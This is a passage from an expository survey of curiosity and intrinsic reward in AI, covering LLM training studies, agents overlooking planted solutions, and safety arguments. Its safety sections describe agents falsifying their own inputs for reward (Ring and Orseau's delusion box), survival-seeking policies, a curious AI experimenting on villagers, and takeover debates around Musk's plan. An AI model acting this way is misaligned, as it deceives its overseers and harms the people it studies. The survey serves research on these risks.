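
Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, first trained a model without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. They took the idea from experiments in which rats wandered through a maze without food. When the experimenters later added food, the rats' performance improved abruptly, which suggested that they had already learned the layout. In the first stage of training, the model wrote four answers to each mathematics problem, and the program gave every answer an advantage of 1 without checking it. A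 penalty kept the model from moving too far from its starting point. In the second stage, the researchers rewarded correct answers as usual.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
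| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without rewards. Two-stage training beat ordinary rewarded training by a much smaller margin, 0.4 to 3.1 points on average, and did worse on some benchmarks. Each score is the best average the model reached on the test problems, which tends to inflate all the results. Each stage was set to 500 training steps, so the two-stage models appear to have trained for longer.

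Xiong and colleagues also tested models on operating phones and websites from screenshots. On one set of longer Android tasks, unrewarded training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct steps from 38.6% to 49.1%, but a 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell slightly, from 56.9% to 56.2%. Training the larger model with rewards lowered its rate to about 51%, whether or not the unrewarded training came first.

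The comparison with the rats seems weak, at least for mathematics. A rat in a maze sees new walls and turns, but the model saw only problems and its own unchecked answers. Llama 8B's score on a set of school-level problems rose from 23.0 to 64.4, which suggests that it could already solve many of them and had been failing for some other reason, perhaps the way it presented its answers. Xiong and colleagues' mathematical explanation assumes that the answers this training favours tend to be better, which is most of what needs explaining.

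### Sampling and investigating

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, argues that most language-model agents that researchers call curious can vary their answers, or become surer of them, without learning anything new about the world. At any moment during use, such a model is a fixed function from the text in front of it to the probabilities of the next token. Raising the temperature or generating many answers and keeping the best changes how a program samples from those probabilities, and looking up documents changes the text, but the function stays the same.

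The paper proposes reserving the word "curious" for systems that meet four conditions, with a fifth for systems that investigate open-ended questions. It also suggests behavioural tests for the first four:

| Condition | What the system must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, not what it will write | The system predicts an outcome before acting, and researchers score the prediction against what happens |
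| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the episode because of what it observes | Errors on unseen cases fall by more than those of a control system that didn't get the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions whose results should improve its predictions | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and stops doing so when researchers remove its intrinsic reward |
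| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its context, the text it can currently read | Accuracy survives clearing the context but not clearing its stored memory as well |
| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

Suppose an agent has two theories about why a new material cracks, heat and moisture. It would learn little from warming a damp sample, because both theories predict a crack, but warming a dry one can distinguish between them. An agent that lists experiments and runs them in any order may do either. A curious agent should predict the results under each theory, choose the dry sample, and remember the outcome when it plans the next experiment.

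Researchers can often check the conditions by reading a system's design. They need the tests when any prediction happens inside a neural network, where it is hard to observe. Passing the tests would show that a system behaves as the conditions require, but not how it does so. For an untested system, the paper concludes that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which leaves open whether the system is curious.

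CDE fails the first condition because its perplexity bonus depends on the model's own answers, and Intuitor's reward would fail for the same reason. The paper makes the same criticism of CoVo, which rewards consistent reasoning and adds a perplexity bonus. According to the paper, these methods can still be useful because varied answers help a model avoid getting stuck.

Reflexion, which stores comments on past failures, and Voyager, which builds a library of reusable code, both learn something from their surroundings. But neither scores its predictions about what will happen, so neither can choose an action because the result would improve those predictions. The AI Scientist, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for research results, algorithms or better programs. They can choose what to try next, but they do not meet the fifth condition because people set the problem and the measure of success.

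The system in *WorldLLM* (2025) receives the most favourable verdict. Its theories are sentences, which a language model revises to fit the results of the system's actions. The system chooses those actions only for intrinsic reward. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, it meets the first four conditions without any change to the language model's weights. SENSEI and AutoDiscovery also choose actions by what they expect to learn, but none of the three systems fully chooses what to investigate. For WorldLLM, people specified which theories the system could consider.

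The argument is partly about the word "curiosity", which has always been less precise than the conditions. Read strictly, the first condition would exclude random network distillation and visit counts, two standard methods in curiosity research, because neither predicts how the environment will respond to an action. The distinction between varying one's answers and finding something out is still useful, because only the latter can give a system information that neither it nor its developers had.

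### Learning within the context

Language models can learn during an episode through in-context learning, which doesn't change their weights. For example, a model given ten examples of an unfamiliar code will often decipher an eleventh. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* concedes that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions. But it doesn't by itself lead the model to seek out informative examples, and what the model has learned disappears when the examples leave the context.

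Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tried to supply the missing choice of examples. They first trained a model to predict observations in many different environments, then froze it. A separate policy chose the actions and earned reward when its observations helped the frozen model. For each observation, they compared predictions of everything that came later, with and without that observation in the context:

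reward = Σ [ln P(later observation | full context) − ln P(later observation | context with this observation hidden)]

If an observation raises the probability of a later one from 10% to 40%, its score for that prediction is ln 4, or about 1.39. Measuring learning progress normally requires retraining a world model repeatedly, but here the program only has to run the frozen model twice.

The researchers proved that no reward of this kind can measure information gain correctly in every environment. If an agent knows a house perfectly but a revolving door leaves it in a random room, seeing the kitchen helps it predict which room will come next. It earns a reward for this even though it has learned nothing about the house.

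The problem disappears when each result depends only on the action and the unknown facts, as when a chemist starts every test with a fresh sample. Then, on average, the reward never exceeds the true information gain, and it approaches that value as the episode gets longer. A version of learning progress also works, but it overestimates the information gain.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested both learning rewards and plain prediction error in three settings of this kind. In one, the agent measured an unknown function at points on a checkerboard where some squares gave noisy readings. The policy rewarded for prediction error went to the noisy squares, and as training went on, its reward rose but the data it collected became less useful. The policies trained on the learning rewards did as well as one trained directly on the test score.

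The other settings were Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden sequence of colours, and Alchemy, which pairs 108 kinds of stone with six potions, giving 648 combinations to learn about. All the rewards worked well in the ordinary versions. When the researchers made one colour or one kind of stone give random results, the prediction-error reward did worse than choosing at random, but the new reward remained effective in both settings.

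This demonstrates that in-context learning can supply a curiosity reward, but the frozen models were small and trained specifically for each setting. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large general models often estimate probabilities poorly, and that a model trained on random actions may predict badly once a policy starts choosing informative ones. The impossibility result applies to most tasks that language-model agents do, such as editing a program, because these tasks change the environment.

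### Agents that ignore the answer

Another objection is that language-model agents now run commands, read the results and adjust what they do. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* replies that interacting with an environment doesn't guarantee learning from it. It cites *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, in which Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete, clearly labelled solution in each task's environment. They recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether it then opened or ran it. On two sets of programming and computer tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing emails, it was a command described as returning the complete solution.

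The results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b were:

| Tasks | Saw the solution | Used it | Tasks solved normally | Tasks solved with a solution present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Two other models showed the same gap. To check whether the agents thought using the solution would be cheating, or suspected a trap, the researchers had a language model read what the agents wrote in the three turns after they saw it. It found no case of suspicion, and at most 4.9% of the agents that didn't use the solution said they preferred their own approach. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% never mentioned the solution. The agents may have had reasons they didn't write down, but renaming the file made little difference, even when the new name was an instruction to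 read it first.

Several changes helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs with low reasoning effort and 37% with high effort. A message asking it to reflect when it first saw the file raised this to 53%. On SWE-Bench, adding a special editing tool reduced use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3%, although the agent solved more tasks. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool start editing out of habit instead of looking around. Three attempts to train agents to take more notice of their surroundings failed.

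The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The test is also narrower than the five conditions. An agent that opens the file to finish its task is still acting for the task's reward, so a high score wouldn't show that it acts to learn. The low scores are more informative, because an agent that overlooks a labelled solution is unlikely to notice subtler evidence that its plan is wrong.

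### Changing the weights

The last objection is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so a model can improve its predictions from experience. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* replies that these changes come too early, because developers usually train a model before releasing it. The earlier training can't help the model revise its expectations about what it has just seen. Methods that keep updating the weights during use would come closer to meeting the conditions, as would training a model to learn better within an episode.

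Further training can narrow what an agent tries. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of computer tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the solutions present. On a single attempt, the AppWorld-trained copy solved 44% of the tasks and the broadly trained copy solved 35%. With ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more (69% against about 66%) and was more likely to use the solution at least once (42% against 27%).

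The timing matters less for the question of who directs the learning. When CDE trains a model, the model's probabilities help determine how much each answer changes its weights, though people chose the problems and a program checks the answers. A system can therefore influence its own training without meeting the conditions for curiosity. WorldLLM, by contrast, meets the first four conditions and investigates its surroundings, but its weights stay fixed.

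## Whether curiosity makes an agent dangerous or safe

An agent that seeks its own experience has to act on the world to get it, and it may do damage while doing so. But it may be safer in one respect than an agent rewarded with points, because it can gain less by cheating. Theorists have argued for both views, mostly using idealised agents that no computer could run.

### An agent that can falsify its own inputs

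A robot rewarded when its camera shows a clean floor could clean the floor or tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would choose the photograph. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's sensors that runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can make itself observe whatever it likes.

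Their agents are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. It gives shorter programs more weight, discards those that make wrong predictions, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Ring and Orseau compared four versions with different utilities:

- The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward.
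- The goal-seeking agent has to observe that it has reached some goal. It uses the box when faking those observations is quicker than reaching the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent earns utility for each correct prediction, so it makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent, which Laurent Orseau had devised, earns utility for ruling out possible worlds.

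The first agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time it assigns a two-thirds probability to the box existing.

The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the programs that still fit its history h. Suppose eight programs are equally likely at first. If the agent opens a real door and half of them are wrong about what is behind it, ρ falls from 1 to 0.5 and the utility rises from −1 to −0.5. If the agent instead sets the box to show a row of zeros, every program that includes the box predicts zeros, so the agent rules out none of them and its utility stays at −1.

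Ring and Orseau call these points arguments rather than proofs. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they show only that an optimal version, which already knows how its world works, wouldn't consistently use the box. They expect a version that is still learning to behave similarly.

The argument also depends on what counts as knowledge. Their agent seeks inputs that it can't predict, which works when the world is a deterministic program. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that in a partly random world, such an agent gets distracted by noise, which is the noisy-TV problem. The button that changed the television channel in Burda's maze was something like a delusion box for the agents. A later version of the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the distraction by seeking information gain.

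Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can get maximum reward for as long as its code stays the same, so under some simplifying conditions its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. A knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact to keep learning, but it gains nothing from survival alone.

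They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They mean that it would do what its designers specified, which is not necessarily good for people. An agent that cannot satisfy itself with false observations has to keep investigating the real world, and that could include investigating people.

### Why exploring everything is fatal

Burda's agents could die thousands of times because the game always restarted. Many mathematical results in reinforcement learning similarly assume ergodicity, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens without this assumption.

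Their theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents, which must eventually do as well as any agent could from their current position, in every environment a computer could simulate. An agent at the bottom of an inescapable pit meets this standard even if it does nothing, because no agent could do better from there. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", which means the real environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever.

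Suppose the agent keeps passing a red button. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Assume that the agent presses the button some finite number of times and then never again.
2. There is another possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more press would bring maximal reward forever.
3. In that environment, the agent is missing out every time it passes the button, so it isn't optimal there.
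4. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in every possible environment, so no finite number of presses is enough. The same reasoning applies to any plan that a computer could carry out, however long.
5. If one of those plans has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent will eventually be unlucky. With a 1% chance, it survives 100 tries with a probability of 37% and 500 tries with a probability of 0.7%.

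The agent avoids destruction only if it permanently loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, and compare this to the way mental hospitals keep pens away from patients. The theorem also applies to events other than the agent's own destruction. Any event that remains within the agent's power will eventually happen, which could include the agent burning down a laboratory with people inside.

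The theorem gives no timescale, so a real agent might be switched off long before anything went wrong. It also doesn't cover most of the curious agents built so far, since none of the usual bonuses guarantees optimal behaviour in every possible environment. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent the theorem does cover, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

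AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this step never comes. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying the second action.

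An agent that leaves some options untried may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and was bothered that he could never find out. An agent has to leave some questions like this unanswered if it is to survive. Cohen and colleagues propose letting a mentor do the exploring, and they tested this approach on a simulated grid.

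### Would a maximally curious AI spare humanity?

Elon Musk argued in July 2023 that making an AI maximally curious and truthful was probably the safest approach, because a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence (Fortune, 2023). He thought humanity was probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

He gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe needs true beliefs, since a rocket designed on false ones will blow up. People are part of the universe, and nobody knows how they will develop. If the AI eliminated them, it could never find out, and it would gain only the materials for a few more robots or solar cells identical to those it already had. Musk said that the AI should therefore value variety ("scope")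 as well as quantity ("scale").

The mathematics of curiosity gives some support to the point about variety. In Schmidhuber's terms, a thousand identical robots offer little compression progress because they take hardly more space to store than one, while a society with a history offers a great deal. The argument also avoids the problem of deciding whose morality to program into an AI. And it doesn't require people to stay in control, which Musk regards as unrealistic once machines are vastly more intelligent. He presents all this as a matter of probability and calls it the best goal he can think of.

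Schmidhuber's view is similar in part. The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) takes its title from him. But in an interview for BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in one another, just as politicians are interested in other politicians. He thought people could survive this, because humans haven't wiped out ants, despite being smarter. But many individual ants die when somebody builds a house on their nest. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also dismissed the idea of ensuring that all AIs are provably friendly, because users will give their systems many different goals.

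The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might learn what it wanted to know about people and then lose interest in them, or decide that scanning people and running simulations would take fewer resources than keeping a whole society going.

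Patel raised a related objection: even if people are more interesting than rocks, the AI could turn the same matter into something more interesting than people. Musk answered that destroying humanity would free up very little matter. This is a good reply if the AI is choosing between humanity and slightly more of what it already has, but a weaker one if the AI can replace people with something new. By the same reasoning, the AI would also have a reason to keep only as many people as it needs to study, in whatever conditions suit its studies.

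*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same criticism of an AI that cares about truth above everything else, arguing that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

Some replies concern whether anyone could build such an AI. A developer might reward an AI for behaving curiously and still not know what goal it had learned. In one of Alexander's examples, the AI learns to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, points out that people are far more curious about gossip than about chemistry. To make an AI find the same things interesting as people do, someone would have to specify human interests, which the post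 argues is no easier than specifying human values.

Alexander sympathizes with Musk's aim and thinks that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. His most practical objection is that an owner can order an obedient AI to be curious and later order it to stop, but has no such control over an AI whose basic goal is curiosity.

### What the reward formulas pay for

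"Interesting" is a vague word, but the formulas for intrinsic reward are exact, and they give Musk's argument mixed support at best.

An agent rewarded for prediction error would get some reward from people, because they are hard to predict, but more from the noisy television. Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity would give an extremely high score to something boring, such as random noise. He was right about prediction error, but less so about learning progress and information gain.

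If an agent receives a novelty bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has met a particular kind of person, the bonus for the 10,000th meeting is a hundredth of the bonus for the first. The agent would have a reason to find something else, or to change people so that they counted as new.

Information gain is the reward that best supports Musk's argument, because people offer so much to learn. However, the agent earns this reward by making observations, so people it isn't studying have no value to it except as future subjects. An agent that starts with finite uncertainty can also gain only a finite amount of information. People's behavior may remain unpredictable long after the agent has stopped learning anything from it about how people work.

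Nor does the formula distinguish between watching people and experimenting on them. Suppose an agent has two equally likely theories about a village. According to one, there is a 90% chance that most of the villagers would leave in a drought, and according to the other, the chance is 10%. For ordinary years, both theories make the same predictions. Watching the village for an ordinary year therefore gains the agent nothing. Cutting off the water gains it an average of 0.37 nats:

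information gain = ln 2 − [−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1] = 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37

The designers could add a penalty for harming villagers, but then the penalty would be protecting the village.

Musk's argument also depends on the agent caring about the distant future. Burda's RND agents discounted novelty so steeply that an observation 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. Such an agent has almost no reason to preserve anything for later study. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent does have a reason, because it values only what it knows at some distant date. But it needs to preserve a source of information only until it has learned what it can from it.

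An empowerment reward gives an agent a direct reason to seek power, and it doesn't measure interest. None of these formulas includes a term for how people fare. Curiosity might lead an agent to keep people alive in some circumstances, but only as a side effect that depended on the agent's horizon, its alternatives, and how much it already knew.

### Curiosity as an ingredient of capable systems

Even if curiosity is a poor goal for a finished AI, developers may need it to build one. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues this in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised January 2026) about possible systems that learn roughly as a brain does. He expects such a system to need an innate drive for curiosity early on, when it knows nothing about the world and has no other reason to investigate it.

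He thinks developers could probably turn the drive off later. By then, a system trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned that looking for new information is useful, and would keep doing it because it helps with the invention.

Byrnes doubts that curiosity alone would be enough even at the start, because nothing directs it towards what people care about. A curious system might look for ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds, or ignore the physical world and spend eternity computing Rule 110, a simple rule that updates a row of cells and produces endlessly complicated patterns. Human babies seem to be innately inclined to attend to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects developers would have to build in something similar.

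He has also argued that curiosity makes a system harder to align with human goals, since the system may put satisfying its curiosity ahead of things people value. In the weighted sum of rewards, this is a conflict between the extrinsic and intrinsic terms. A robot with a large β might leave a patient waiting while it investigates a cupboard. On this view, curiosity makes a system more capable but less safe, which is nearly the reverse of Musk's view.

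The evidence for the first half is mixed. Byrnes cites the progress on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but Taïga's comparison found no such benefit on most other hard games. Dai's curiosity bonus made only a small difference to a language model, but that model had already learned from human text. A system learning from scratch might need curiosity far more, and Byrnes limits his claim to such systems.

### Harm in experiments and in the world

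The harm researchers have demonstrated is much smaller than the harm in these arguments, and almost all of it was in simulations. The endless *Pong* rallies, the emptied gun and the dancing with skulls wasted time or put only game characters at risk. These cases show that an intrinsic reward can produce persistent behaviour that its designers didn't want, which is one step in the argument for danger. None of these experiments tested the further step, in which a capable agent harms people in order to learn about them.

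Real incidents are harder to connect to curiosity. One incident raised in the debate about Musk's plan involved xAI's chatbot, Grok. According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The supplement cites this as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire for truth. Its account mentions a written instruction and problems in the underlying model, but no intrinsic reward. The incident is therefore relevant to whether developers can make an AI care about truth, but it isn't a case of a curious agent doing harm.

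To establish that curiosity caused an accident, investigators would need to know the reward formula used in training, and ideally they would retrain the agent without the curiosity bonus. Researchers can do both with an agent in a simulated maze, but an outsider who sees only a deployed system's behavior usually can't.

### Limiting what an agent explores

The simplest precaution is to let the agent make its mistakes in a simulation. A driving program can crash a simulated car repeatedly without hurting anyone. But simulation protects people only during training, and only from dangers that somebody thought to simulate.

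When an agent has to learn in the real world, designers can restrict what it tries. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow an action only if the agent can probably get back to its current state, or only if it probably leads somewhere similar to places the agent has already seen. A robot following the first rule would stay away from a staircase it could fall down but not climb. How well this rule prevents damage depends on what the program includes in a "state". If the state records only the robot's position, the robot can knock over a vase and still satisfy the rule, because it can roll back to where it was.

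Some safety methods change the objective so that the agent avoids bad or highly variable outcomes, for instance by maximising the lowest reward it can expect given its uncertainty about the world. Curiosity rewards do nearly the opposite by drawing the agent towards places it is uncertain about, so a designer who uses both has to decide which matters more.

People can also supervise risky actions. In some systems a teacher can step in at any time or remove dangerous actions from the agent's options. In others the agent asks for help, for example when its situation is unlike anything it knows. Cohen and colleagues say that blocking dangerous actions is the better solution if the supervisor can recognise them. They think this will often fail in complicated settings, because a person may never perform a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger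 when an agent proposes it.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. When its expected information gain is high, which would make other agents explore, Mentee becomes more likely to let a more careful mentor pick the next action. Otherwise it does whatever it currently believes will earn the most reward. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

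The researchers tested Mentee in 2020 on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Some squares held dispensers that gave 1 point with a probability of 0.75. Each square also had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave −30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The researchers compared Mentee with Inq and two other agents with guarantees of asymptotic optimality, averaging the results over 20 runs.

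The rival agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee earned more reward than any of them, and more than its mentor, because it learned where the dispensers were and went back to them. It deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of its steps. The experiment demonstrates the idea clearly, but the conditions were favourable because the world was tiny and the mentor knew about every trap. A human mentor in a chemical plant would not know every danger. Even with a perfect mentor, Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues note that it could still cause a disaster while pursuing reward if it generalised wrongly from what it had learned.

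They compare the arrangement to childhood. Parents try to make a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm but not its neck, until it knows which risks are too dangerous to take.

Designers can also reduce the curiosity bonus over time. A novelty bonus fades by itself, but it grows again in an unfamiliar place, perhaps just when caution matters most. Setting the bonus's weight, β, to zero prevents this. But the policy keeps its learned behavior until further training changes it, and, as Byrnes's solar-cell example suggests, a capable agent may keep seeking information because its other goals require it.

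## Which decisions a curious agent makes about its own learning

Whether a curious agent directs its own learning depends on which part of the learning one asks about. Somebody or something has to make at least seven decisions. For the agent in the marsh, they are:

- **Reward formula:** whether the agent earns points only for the coin, or also for unfamiliar squares.
- **Environment:** where the path, the marsh and the coin are.
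- **Goals:** what the agent is trying to reach at the moment, such as the coin or the twelfth square.
- **Experience gathered:** which squares the agent visits.
- **Experience used for training:** whether the program learns from every step or only from some.
- **Update rule:** how each step changes the agent's estimates, including the values of α and γ.
- **When to stop:** how many attempts the agent gets.

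The table shows who makes these decisions in five systems. A decision counts as the machine's if it depends on what the machine has learned so far, and as people's if they fix it in advance. The last column is for active learning, in which a program that learns from labelled examples chooses which examples people will label.

| Decision | Random explorer | RND agent | Agent choosing goals by learning progress | Model proposing its own problems | Active learner |
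|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | People | People | People | People | People (a measure of error) |
| Environment | People | People | People | People supply the checker, the model writes the problems | People supply the unlabelled examples |
| Goals | People | People | Machine, usually from a set people supply | Machine, within kinds of problem that people define | People |
| Experience gathered | Chance, then the learned policy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine picks, people label |
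| Experience used | People | People | People | People | People |
| Update rule | People | People | People | People | People |
| When to stop | People | People | People | People | People |

People make most of the decisions in every column. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) similarly write that current AI systems in general outsource their learning to human experts, who collect and prepare the data, build and adjust the training recipe, and monitor the results. A curious agent takes over part of the data collection, and people still do the rest.

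Programs could take over some of the decisions listed here as made by people. Agent57's bandit already sets a small part of the reward formula by picking the weight of the novelty bonus from a list. In prioritised experience replay, which Dupoux and colleagues cite, an agent trains more often on the experiences where its value estimates were most wrong, so its mistakes determine which experience it uses. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a system that monitors another model's training and makes limited corrections as it runs, which hands part of the update rule to a program.

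### Where rewards come from

The strongest reason to say that designers direct the learning is that the agent doesn't choose what it finds rewarding (first row of the table). An agent rewarded for finding new rooms can learn to value a corridor that leads to them, but it didn't choose to be rewarded for new rooms. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated intrinsic rewards as hard-wired from the start of the agent's life. They also pointed out that all rewards are internal, since even an animal's reward for eating is a signal in its own brain. It therefore makes little difference to who directs the learning that a curiosity bonus comes from inside the agent.

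Singh and colleagues then asked what would make one reward better than another. Their answer uses a separate score, called fitness, which the agent never receives:

best reward = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h)

Here h is everything that happens to an agent trained on r in one environment, F is its fitness, and the average covers many environments. In nature, fitness is reproductive success, while the reward might be for sweetness.

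They tested this on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food disappeared. Each meal added 1 to its fitness. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps but no food appeared until halfway through, so nothing it did in the first half could affect its fitness directly.

The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, with positive rewards for having eaten. An agent with this reward learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so it already knew how when food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning to open boxes then.

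In a second experiment, the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, but drinking did not itself increase its fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on eating also penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent didn't eat enough.

These results show that a search can produce a reward for exploring or manipulating things without anyone writing that reward by hand. But the winning reward for opening boxes is the same on the thousandth opening as on the first, regardless of what the agent knows, so it isn't a curiosity bonus like RND's. The researchers chose the fitness score, the world and the range of possible rewards. The agent had to learn where the boxes were, because their locations changed from one world to the next.

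An agent doesn't choose its own reward formula, but people don't choose theirs either. Natural selection shaped what a student finds interesting, yet she still directs her studies in the ordinary sense when she picks her own courses. The origin of the reward therefore can't settle by itself whether an agent directs its own learning. The more important difference is that an operator can inspect an agent during training and change its reward or switch it off, while natural selection can't intervene in a student's studies partway through. The case that designers direct the agent's learning therefore depends more on whether anyone monitors what it learns than on who wrote the formula.

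Dupoux and colleagues propose a system in which people would make far fewer of these decisions. A controller called System M would choose the data, switch between learning by watching and by acting, and apply the training recipe. An outer search would design System M by comparing the fitness of whole simulated lifetimes, much as Singh and colleagues compared rewards. People would define only the fitness score and the environments.

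This is a blueprint, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. Each lifetime gives the outer search only one data point, so the search might need millions of lifetimes. They also warn that greater autonomy in exploration makes it harder to keep a system to its intended objectives, and suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to constrain it.

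### Two runs of the same agent

The argument that a curious agent directs its own learning starts with behavior its designers can't foresee. Burda and colleagues designed the random network distillation (RND) bonus, but they didn't specify that the agent should jump back and forth over a skull in Montezuma's Revenge.

Suppose an operator starts two runs of an RND agent with identical code on the same game. Each attempt begins at a fork and ends in either the left room, which has ropes to climb, or the right room, which has a rolling skull. The agent's first random move takes it left in run A and right in run B.

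RND's errors are hard to work out by hand, so let the bonus be 1/√N, which also shrinks as a room becomes familiar. The agent learns by Q-learning with α = 0.5, and all its estimates start at zero. If it always follows its highest estimate after the first move, run A goes like this:

| Attempt | Bonus in the left room | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
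| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

By the hundredth attempt, the ropes are worth very little, but the agent still goes left because it has no experience of the right room. In Run B, the agent has learned about skulls instead of ropes, and it still goes right because it has no experience of the left room.

An agent that sometimes moves at random would eventually try the other door, get a bonus of 1 and change its habits. In a small world, the agent would therefore learn much the same things in any two long runs. In a large game, each room leads to others, and the agent may run out of time before it tries the other door. Aubret and colleagues add that detachment, in which an agent loses track of a distant reward, is worse for algorithms that learn only from what the current policy does.

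People who credit these decisions to the designers can reply that both agents followed the same rule and that a random number made the difference. Neither agent compared ropes with skulls and preferred one. The two runs would have been identical if they had started from the same random seed on a fully repeatable system.

But luck explains only the first attempt. An agent that chose a door at random every time would have entered each room about 50 times in 100 attempts, whatever its first move. The RND agent entered one room 100 times because, after a chance first choice, its estimates led it to keep choosing the same room. The designers made the agent look for unfamiliar rooms, but which rooms it learned about depended on its history. They could have influenced that too, by locking a door or restarting the run, but only if they had noticed what was happening.

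### What curiosity adds

The same thing can happen without curiosity. If each room contained an identical coin, an agent rewarded only for coins could settle on whichever coin it found first.

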